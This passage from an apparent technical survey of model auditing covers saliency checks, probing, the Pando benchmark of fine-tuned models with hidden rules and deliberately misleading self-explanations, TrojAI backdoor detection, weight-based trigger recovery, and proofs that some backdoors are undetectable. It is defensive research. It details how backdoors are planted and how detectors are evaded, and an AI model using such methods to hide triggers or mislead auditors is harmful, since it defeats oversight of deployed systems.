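Adebayo and colleagues tested the practical consequences on 200 people, some of whom they warned about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings:

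| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Treated model, not warned | Treated model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered unwarned participants' rating of the treated model by one point, to 3. That is only the middle of the scale, and a cautious reviewer would want a clear rejection. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV clearly rejected the model. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both the treated and the normal model, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

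### Twelve normal networks as a yardstick

Denain and Steinhardt (2022) supplied the missing comparison between seeds in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random seed. They then compared these normal networks with 24 anomalous ResNet-50s of seven kinds, testing whether explanations of the anomalous networks differed from explanations of the normal ones by more than the normal networks' explanations differed from each other.

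For a network f and a picture x, the anomaly score is

A(f, x) = (mean distance from f's map to the 12 reference maps) / (mean distance between two reference maps)

The distance is LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgements of how similar two images look. A score near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher score means the map is unusual. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary test images and counted a network as detected if its average exceeded each of the 12 references' averages.

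They tested four kinds of saliency map and caricatures, which are artificial images that show what one layer of the network responds to in a picture. The table shows how many networks each method detected. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, had identical results.

| Anomaly | Networks | Guided Backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
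|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training against adversarial images | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Training on images with altered textures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some or all images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One class left out | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did well on the first three anomalies, but most of those networks had clearly lower accuracy on ordinary images, so an accuracy test would have detected them. Denain and Steinhardt took these networks from other research groups, which in some cases had used a different batch size or training length, and the maps may partly reflect those differences. They trained the other 14 networks themselves with the same recipe as the references, so the lower half of the table is the fairer test, and no method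 did well on all of it. Caricatures detected every backdoor but only one of the four networks trained with printed class numbers, while Integrated Gradients had nearly the opposite results.

Some of these detections are no more than chance would produce. If a method is insensitive to an anomaly, the anomalous network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the 12 normal networks. Each of the 13 networks is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the false-positive rate is 1/13, or 7.7%. For a group of k such networks, the probability that at least one scores higher than all 12 normal networks is k/(12 + k). This is one third for the six backdoored networks, so the single backdoor that Integrated Gradients detected is no evidence of sensitivity. It is one quarter for four networks, so chance could explain the single detections in the row for printed numbers. Those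 detections may still be genuine, because one of the four networks had numbers on all its training images and lost a lot of accuracy without them. Chance is unlikely to explain four detections out of four (1 in 1,820) or six out of six (1 in 18,564).

These probabilities depend on how Denain and Steinhardt scored the references, which they do not specify. If they applied the formula as written, each reference's 12 distances would include its distance to itself, which is zero. The references' scores would then average 11/12, or about 0.92, while another normal network would score about 1 on average. Chance detections would be more common than one in 13, and far more common if scores vary by only a few percent between seeds. Five methods failed to detect any of the four networks with a missing class or blurred faces, which suggests that Denain and Steinhardt left out the zeros. Anyone who reuses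 the score can avoid this problem by comparing each of the 13 networks with the other 12.

The choice of distance also affects the results. Denain and Steinhardt recomputed everything with two other versions of LPIPS, and the overall findings held. But the number of backdoors that Guided Backpropagation detected fell from four to one with one version and rose to five with the other. With both versions, the method also flagged one of the three networks with a missing class, which would happen by chance about a fifth of the time.

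They then made the task easier by including images that should bring out the unusual behaviour. For each anomaly with a well-defined set of affected inputs, they mixed 40 of these images, such as ones with the backdoor trigger, with 40 ordinary ones. They measured how often an affected image had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one, where guessing gives 50%. All four saliency methods reached at least 94% on every backdoor, including Integrated Gradients, which had detected one backdoored network in six from ordinary images. Integrated Gradients needed the trigger to be in the image, just as the maps of the bone-age models needed the tag.

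Missing classes remained hard even then. Only 2 of 33 results were above 70%, both for a network trained without images of Welsh springer spaniels. The test may be partly at fault, because if a network labels a spaniel as some other dog, a correct map of that decision may still mark the dog.

Denain and Steinhardt argue that their tests are easy, so failing them is strong evidence against a method, while passing them is only weak evidence for it. Real models differ in more than their random seeds, which makes "normal" harder to define. Half of the planted backdoors also affected 30 to 50% of the training images, far more than an attacker would need.

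### What better settings cannot fix

Someone whose saliency method fails such a test may hope to improve it, with more computation or a different setting. For one large family of methods, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this hope has a limit. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method. Both compare the picture with a baseline, such as a blank image or the average of the training data, and both have two properties:

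- Completeness: the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem covers questions about how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether its output changes when a feature changes slightly. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the feature's score can guarantee a sensitivity higher than its worst-case false-positive rate, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

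To see why, suppose a classifier's horse score depends on how dark a tag is, from 0 (blank, the baseline) to 1 (as it appears in the picture), and that the rest of the picture contributes separately. Completeness and linearity then require the tag's attribution to be the score at darkness 1 minus the score at darkness 0. Here are three possible classifiers.

| How the horse score depends on darkness | Attribution | Effect of a small change near 1 |
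|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by darkness 0.5, then stays there | 1 | None |
| Rises from 0 to 1 by darkness 0.5, then falls back to 0 | 0 | Yes |

The first two classifiers get the same attribution but behave differently near the actual picture. The third gets an attribution of zero although it is highly sensitive there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both, because one can always adjust how the model behaves farther from the input. Computing the attributions more accurately doesn't help, since those in the table are already exact. Changing the baseline only changes which models get the same attribution.

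The plain gradient gives the right answer in all three rows because it measures exactly the effect of a very small change. But it would be zero for the second classifier, even though removing the tag makes that classifier's horse score disappear. In this example, the attribution equals the effect of removing the tag, which is often what an auditor wants to know, but this doesn't hold in general once features interact.

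The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show which features the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients and two similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. These results do not contradict the four detections by Integrated Gradients in Denain and Steinhardt's experiment, because that experiment only required the method to produce unusual maps, not maps from which someone could infer what the network would do.

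Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing this directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. For a group of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a given sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The spurious score works the same way, by adding the tag to each picture, so someone again has to think of the tag first.

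### A probe finds what the model cannot use

Probes can give a different kind of false positive, by recovering a property that the model doesn't use. Researchers had long taken a probe's success as a sign that the model relied on the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that inference by training models on data in which the property could not help with the task.

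The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues started with the full dataset of 392,702 training pairs and selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it cannot help to solve the task. For comparison, they trained models on an equally large sample of the full dataset, where tense does vary. They built similar subsets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

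A probe was then used to predict the property from each model's representations of separate sentences in which the property varied. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results for one of the four designs, a network that processes the sentence in both directions and averages its activations.

| Property | Starting word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
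|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Tense | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | Random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Across all four designs, the gap between the two training conditions was at most 2.7 points. A researcher with only the first model would have reported that it encodes tense with 83% accuracy, and might have concluded that tense matters for the task. But the second model encodes tense with the same accuracy even though tense is useless for its task.

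Most of the information came from the word vectors, a list of numbers for each word that the models took from earlier training on a large text collection. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell by about 20 points, but it stayed above chance and was still about the same whether or not tense had varied.

They found the effect even in an artificial task with no word meanings. The model had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the model's representation. The probe did less well on models with smaller representations, which have less room for irrelevant information.

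A probe's failure can be more informative than its success, because a model probably does not rely on a property that a reasonably capable probe cannot recover. When a probe succeeds, the model may or may not rely on the property. Finding out requires intervening on the activations or comparing probes across models that differ in whether the property was useful.

For text, pretraining can also affect the attributions. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote each of 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so an attribution should mark those words. The attributions were more accurate when the researchers retrained more of the network, particularly the word vectors.

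### Planted rules in language models

In 2026, *Pando* extended these questions to language models, using far more models than the earlier tests. Its 720 models are fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion weights. Each model answers yes or no about cases described by ten fields. For example, it might decide whether to buy a car based on fields such as brand, price and colour. The hidden rule behind its answers uses one to four of the fields. In a scenario about policy violations, the rule might give "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70.

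A third of the models explain their answers faithfully, a third explain them falsely, and a third give no explanation. The false explanations name none of the fields that the rule uses. Before testing any tool, *Pando* checked the models' behaviour and kept only those that followed their rule in more than 95% of 2,000 new cases, written in a format not used in training.

The auditor is a language model. It receives ten cases with the audited model's answers, plus one tool's output for the same cases, and proposes a rule for those answers. A second language model applies the proposed rule to 90 other cases, and the score is the share of the audited model's answers that the rule predicts correctly.

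| What the auditor gets besides the ten answers | No explanation trained | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

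To get an explanation, the auditor starts the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and lets the model continue. When the model has learned to be truthful, this explanation beats every tool. When it has learned to mislead, the auditor does slightly worse than with no explanation. RelP, a refinement of the gradient that uses adjusted rules to pass the score back through the layers, does best in the other two cases, followed by the plain gradient. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of internal features on the answer, add almost nothing to the ten answers in any of the cases.

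The gains are modest. The 90% interval around each figure is about two points either way, so RelP's lead of 4.7 points over the bare answers is fairly secure, while the plain gradient's lead of 2.9 points is less so. All tools were tested on the same models, so a paired comparison would be more precise. *Pando* also includes a simple program that uses no tool and no language model. It generates many decision trees that fit the ten answers and combines their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as the gradient and, for misleading models, practically as well as RelP. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much here as access to the model's gradients, but an auditor of a real model would seldom know that form.

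RelP looks better on the easier task of identifying which fields the rule uses. On a score that combines missed fields and false alarms, it reached 78.4% when the models had learned no explanation, compared with 61.6% for the ten answers alone. Much of this advantage disappears in the prediction score because the auditor also needs the exact thresholds to predict answers. With four-field rules, every approach predicted only 57 to 61% of the answers.

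*Pando* also suggests why some tools did so badly. Within each scenario, its models train on the same kind of prompts and differ only in the rule behind the answers, so they are in effect matched controls for one another. Across 80 of the car-buying models, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for the gradient and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and the autoencoder methods. The logit lens's scores depended most on which field was being scored, which accounted for 47% of their variation. Its output about a car's colour was much the same whether or not the model's rule used colour, just as a probe for tense gives much the same output when the model doesn't use tense.

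This analysis uses the tools' scores directly, so replacing GPT-5.1 with a stronger auditor would not change the result. Better use of the same tools may not change much either. An AI research agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, including many with autoencoder features and attention weights, and ended up only one to two points above RelP.

The failures in *Pando* are more convincing than the successes. Its rules depend on fields that the prompt spells out, so a gradient method can add up its scores over the words of each field and compare the totals. This wouldn't work for a hidden tendency to flatter the user, for example, because no field in the prompt would correspond to it. The models are also small, and all of them learned their rules by the same kind of fine-tuning.

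## Comparing suspect models with clean ones to detect backdoors

An auditor who gets a model from an outside supplier seldom knows which tag to paste into a picture or which rule to test for, but she does have the model's weights. If she also has many other models of the same design, some clean and some with planted backdoors, she can look for differences between the two groups and check which group the suspect model resembles, without having to guess the trigger. But the groups may also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend, and a detector can learn those differences instead.

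### Nineteen thousand labelled models

The largest collection of this kind comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. TrojAI calls backdoors trojans. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the test team trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion weights.

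The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and usually three sets of models. The first round had 1,000 models for training detectors, 100 for testing them and 100 held in reserve. Research teams received the training models, labelled clean or trojaned, and built a detector. They submitted it as a software package, which the test team ran on the hidden test models using machines with no network connection. This stopped anyone from inspecting the test models by hand. The test team also ran each detector on the public training models to check for overfitting. A detector that does much better on those than on the hidden models has learned peculiarities of the models it was built on.

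The usual metric was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The team planted a backdoor in an image classifier by pasting a coloured polygon into some training pictures and changing their labels. In many models the polygon triggered the backdoor only on one class of object, or only in one position or colour. The team often pasted polygons into pictures of other classes too and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of polygon and class.

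A badly trained classifier makes consistent mistakes that look much like the effect of a backdoor. Misclassification caused false positives throughout the programme, although the test team tried to make all its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool even a clean model. In an early round with language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The poisoned model had seen this phrase so often that it produced the rest whenever a prompt contained the word "mercury". A detector could therefore succeed just by spotting these completions, which an attacker using a more ordinary phrase would have avoided. The team later trained models to answer correctly and then shift into an advertisement whose wording varied between answers.

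### Clean models with trojans

Reese and colleagues also found that models often develop vulnerabilities without any tampering. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. The programme called these vulnerabilities natural trojans, and the horse classifier that relied on a source tag had one.

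A model labeled "clean" has no planted backdoor, but it can still have a natural trojan, a trigger that nobody planted. This complicates the scoring of detectors. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 100 clean models, and 8 of those 10 have a natural trojan. Its measured false-positive rate is 10%, which is the right figure for an auditor who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model. But only two of the ten flags are mistakes if the auditor wants to know whether a small change to the input can hijack the model. Researchers could tell these cases apart by testing the flagged clean models for triggers, as they test treated models to confirm that a planted property took hold.

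### Small models and large reference sets

The TrojAI teams developed two main kinds of detector. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that activates the backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Weight analysis is much faster, and Reese and colleagues report that it worked best on small models when reference sets were available. On large models, the trace of a backdoor became statistically insignificant, and trigger inversion was arguably more successful.

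Model size may not be the only reason. The three rounds with large language models together had 194 models, about 1% of the total. None of those rounds had more than 12 models for training detectors, while the image rounds usually had hundreds. A method that learns from examples would have struggled with 12 models even if they had been small.

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, provide evidence on both points. They asked whether a simple weighted sum of a model's weights could separate clean models from backdoored ones. Their method has four steps:

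1. If all the models were fine-tuned from one ancestor, subtract the ancestor's weights from each model's. Then divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) by the standard deviation of its values.
2. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models in trials on the training set.
3. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose AUC is farthest from 0.5.
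4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these 1,000 numbers into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

Subtracting the ancestor's weights helps a linear classifier only in combination with dividing by the standard deviation, because subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount. The subtraction makes the standard deviation reflect how much fine-tuning changed the tensor, rather than mostly the ancestor's weights, which all the models share. Dividing by it then puts heavily and lightly fine-tuned models on the same scale.

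The table gives the AUC on the hidden test models. The last column shows the best result by any other team, usually obtained with a method adapted to that round.

| Round and task | Training models | Ancestor subtracted | Not subtracted | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
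| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The reinforcement-learning models started from random weights and had no ancestor, so those two columns agree.

In round 13, the classifier did no better than guessing. The test models differed from the training models in their triggers and general make-up. A shortage of examples can't be the main cause, since round 15 had about the same number per architecture (40). The classifier was also overconfident. TrojAI's second score, cross-entropy, penalises confident wrong answers, and a detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69. The classifier got 1.14 in round 13, which is worse. Even in round 16, where it ranked models fairly well, it got 0.69, so its probabilities were no more useful than a constant 50%.

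The method can still work on a new kind of trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small clothing classifiers with two kinds of trigger, fitted the detector on one kind and tested it on the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, but both groups were otherwise trained the same way.

The 400 classifiers also started from random weights, so their hidden units ended up in an arbitrary order, and the 5,000th weight of one model does not correspond to the 5,000th weight of another. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the values within each tensor from smallest to largest. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00 on one set of image classifiers trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. Fine-tuned models keep the unit order of the model they started from, so sorting their weights mostly discards information.

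Huster and colleagues found in practice that their method needs about 50 models. Round 9 had 210 training models, but they were split among nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier. Many of the classifiers did poorly, because with so few models some irrelevant weights separate clean models from backdoored ones by chance. As a rough calculation, suppose 12 of the 23 models are clean and 11 are backdoored. A weight that has nothing to do with backdoors has a 2 in 1,352,078 probability of separating the two groups perfectly. In a model with 100 million weights, about 150 would do so by chance, and a procedure that picks the most discriminating weights will pick those first. With 25 models of each kind, there would almost certainly be no such weights.

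With the round's test models added to the training set, the classifiers had an average AUC of 0.77 on the reserve set. On question answering, the hardest task, the method still did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex models. The researchers suggest that a model with spare capacity can store a backdoor without changing its other weights much. This comparison is better evidence that size matters than the one across TrojAI rounds, because the number of examples was similar, but it covers only three architectures.

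A high AUC shows that planting backdoors changes something in the weights, but it doesn't identify what changes. In round 11, the average size of the weights separated the two groups with 50% accuracy, no better than chance, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of every tensor separately reached 64%. Huster and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why these features work. A classifier like this could be using any consistent difference in how the organisers trained the two groups.

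### Naming the trigger from the weights

A detector that identifies the trigger gives an auditor a specific trigger to test. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identifies the trigger without running the suspect model or using backdoored examples. The method needs only the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as the reference.

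Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities, where the user often suggested an answer. The models learned to give the right answer whatever the user suggested. In 12.5% of the backdoored models' training examples, the question began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", and the target answer agreed with the user, right or wrong. Decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", shared a word with the trigger but were paired with the right answer.

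The first step is to subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's, which gives a matrix of differences, ΔW, for each matrix in the model. The next is to find out what each token looks like when it reaches a given layer. For this, Khilar ran the base model on five neutral sentence openings followed by the token, and averaged the inputs that arrived at the layer. Call this average x(k) for token k. Multiplying it by ΔW shows how differently the two models process that token, and the length of the result is the token's salience:

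salience of k = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

If fine-tuning trained the model to detect "ledger", the matrices that process this token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

Ranking all 49,152 tokens by salience doesn't work. When Khilar computed the ranking for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their saliences had a correlation of +0.78, so one model's saliences account for about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in the other's. Salience mostly measures a property of the base model that every fine-tune inherits.

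The remedy is a null distribution for every token. Khilar took the clean fine-tunes in all possible pairs, computed each token's salience for the difference between the two models in a pair, and recorded the mean and standard deviation. The final score is

z(k) = (salience of k − mean over clean pairs) / standard deviation over clean pairs

In an invented example, "the" has a salience of 5.0 in the suspect model, and a mean of 4.8 and standard deviation of 0.4 among clean pairs, so its standardised score is 0.5. "Ledger" has a salience of 2.0 in the suspect model, but its clean mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so its standardised score is 10. Ranking by raw salience puts "the" first, while ranking by standardised score puts "ledger" first. In a test on three backdoors, the standardised score identified the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

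The standard deviations are imprecise because the ten pairs of clean models come from only five training runs. Two clean models' highest scores at the same place in the network could differ by a factor of two to three.

The method computes token scores for the attention and MLP matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps each token's highest score. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and outputs the highest-scoring token that remains.

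Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure identified one of the trigger's own tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, 8 in SmolLM2-360M and 6 in GPT-2-medium. These backdoors used only six different phrases, each with two or three seeds, and models that share a phrase may not be independent trials. In harder tests on SmolLM2, the misses came from a single phrase, which failed with both of its seeds. Counting phrases instead of models, the true success rate is at least 61% with 95% confidence, compared with 81% if all 14 models were independent. All six phrases also had the same form, two words and a colon.

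The decoys make the test harder, but they also introduce a problem, because word frequency alone could favour the trigger's words. "Ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" occurs in only one decoy. If all prefixes were equally common, "ledger" appeared three times as often as "tally" in training. One early experiment suggests that frequency matters but isn't the whole explanation. When raw salience was measured against the base model, "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a control trained on the same prefixes with honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model.

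An auditor can confirm that the named token triggers the backdoor by deleting it from prompts. When Khilar did this with six backdoored models, the share of triggered prompts on which the model followed the wrong suggestion fell from 100% to 5% on average.

### False alarms from the learning rate

The same score can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flagged a model if its highest token score exceeded the highest score among clean models not used to build the null distribution. This flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, whose scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold. Those two had been fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

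A simplified account shows how this can happen. Suppose every clean fine-tune changes the weights by a shared part c, which comes from the base model and the general nature of fine-tuning, plus an individual part e. Subtracting one clean model from another gives

(c + e₁) − (c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

and the shared part disappears. Now suppose a lower learning rate makes all of the first model's changes a quarter as large:

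¼(c + e₁) − (c + e₂) = −¾c + ¼e₁ − e₂

Three quarters of the shared part remains. All the pairs of models in the null distribution came from one training recipe, so the distribution contains nothing like this remainder, and a harmless model looks abnormal.

Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's changes, at each place in the network, to the median size among clean models before subtracting. In the example, this multiplies the first model's changes by four, so the shared part cancels again. The corrected method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored one. Differences in scale had also inflated the scores of correctly detected models. One backdoored model, trained at twice the usual rate, scored 23 times the threshold before the correction and 11 times the threshold after it.

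With no false alarms among only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%. The correction also adjusts only for scale. A supplier's training recipe may differ from the one used for the clean models in its data, number of steps or choice of which weights to update, and an auditor may not know any of these. The safest null distribution comes from clean models trained with a range of recipes that a supplier might plausibly use.

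### A trace that outlives the backdoor

Even if the method identifies the correct trigger and gives a well-calibrated score, it may not have found the part of the model that produces the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

This shows that the backdoor does not need the scanned weights, though they may still contribute to it. Further resets suggested that the backdoor is spread redundantly over the early layers. No block of four layers was essential, and disabling the backdoor required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. More tellingly, the method still ranked a token of the trigger first in a model that had lost its backdoor during further training. Khilar therefore describes the trace as a correlate of the trigger. It is evidence of what the model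 was trained on, and only a behavioural test can show whether the backdoor still works.

Khilar kept the token embeddings (the table of starting vectors for tokens) of all these models fixed during fine-tuning. The models had at most half a billion weights, and whether the method works on large models is unknown. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Detectors of this kind can also fail against an attacker who knows how they work and trains the model to evade them.

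Outside auditors may not have clean fine-tunes. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, consider a trusted reference model an unrealistic assumption. They built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and tested what a defender can do with only the suspect model and knowledge of which behaviour to look for. One simple method tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a real defender would need luck to have the trigger on the list. Methods that searched for the trigger by following gradients never found it. Defenders can also compare activations instead of weights, but this usually requires a second model too.

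### Backdoors that no comparison can reveal

Better statistics and more clean models can't expose every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

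The definition of undetectability compares two populations, just as TrojAI does. One contains the classifiers that honest training produces, and the other those that the dishonest firm produces. For every test that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the model),

P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0

where the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem size. This is the effect of exposure on a detector's output, and here it is practically zero for every efficient interpretability method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Training more pairs would only measure the zero more precisely.

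Goldwasser and colleagues give several ways to build an undetectable backdoor. One works on any model and uses digital signatures. In effect, the backdoor activates when the input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. It is guaranteed to be undetectable only to auditors who can do no more than query the model, since someone who reads the model's internals might notice the signature check. The stronger constructions remain undetectable to an auditor with all the weights, but they apply to simple networks with a random first layer. The firm uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that has a hidden pattern but looks random to anyone without the key. In random Fourier feature networks, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in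 a high-dimensional grid. In networks with a single layer of ReLU units, it would require solving sparse PCA or planted clique, two problems about finding a small hidden structure in noisy data.

All this depends on these problems being hard. The assumption about lattices still holds, although AI systems overturned several long-held beliefs about hard problems in autumn 2026. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) describes a new quantum algorithm that is asymptotically much faster than earlier ones, but only on lattices with a special algebraic structure. The construction for random Fourier features relies on general lattices, for which Anthropic found no faster attack, quantum or classical. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), three of Anthropic's four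 papers support the security of lattice-based cryptography.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, led to slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices. These attacks still take far longer than polynomial time, and the theorem only needs the problems to have no polynomial-time solution. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also reported finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which. Their statement excludes the new US post-quantum standards, so the signature-based construction can use the signature scheme in those standards. None of these announcements concerns sparse PCA or planted clique. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP, so the theorem remains conditional.

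*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors for a large class of deep networks. The weights of the backdoored and clean networks have almost the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. Bogdanov and colleagues use cryptographic assumptions only to show that nobody without the key can exploit the backdoors, so a breakthrough in solving lattice problems would not make the backdoors detectable.

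In all these proofs, the adversary controls the random numbers or the weights themselves. An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less control, because ordinary training decides how the model stores the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors from poisoned data would usually be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers the case where the rule that decides what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that the attacker then cannot plant a rule that is too hard for a defender with equally many labelled examples to learn. For the attack to work, the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from the poisoned examples, and the defender can run the same procedure. In Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender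 both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger and has to work out the general rule. An auditor usually has no examples and doesn't know whether there is a trigger, so Kaneko's result doesn't prove that an auditor can detect every backdoor planted through data. Khilar presents the 14 recoveries as an instance of that result, but they go beyond it because the method had no trigger examples to learn from. The theorems therefore don't rule out detecting backdoors that come from poisoned data, and how well detectors work on them is an experimental question. If a model's supplier could have chosen the weights or the random numbers, a clean result from any detector is weak evidence of safety. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers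 and require proof that the supplier used them, which would prevent the tampering rather than detect it.

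## Reading what fine-tuning changed: activations, outputs and learned features

Khilar's method recovers a word from a trigger, but most fine-tuning doesn't add anything as compact as a trigger. An auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its ancestor, but not the fine-tuning data, usually wants to know more broadly what the training taught the model. Model diffing is an attempt to find out by comparing the two models.

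To test a diffing method, researchers choose the fine-tuning data, train the model, and see whether the method can recover what the data were about. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the general task WeightDiffQA. The method is given a model, a fine-tuned version of it and a plain-language question about how the two differ, and it has to produce the answer. Test cases for this hard task are easy to make, because researchers can write the answer first and then train a model that makes it true.

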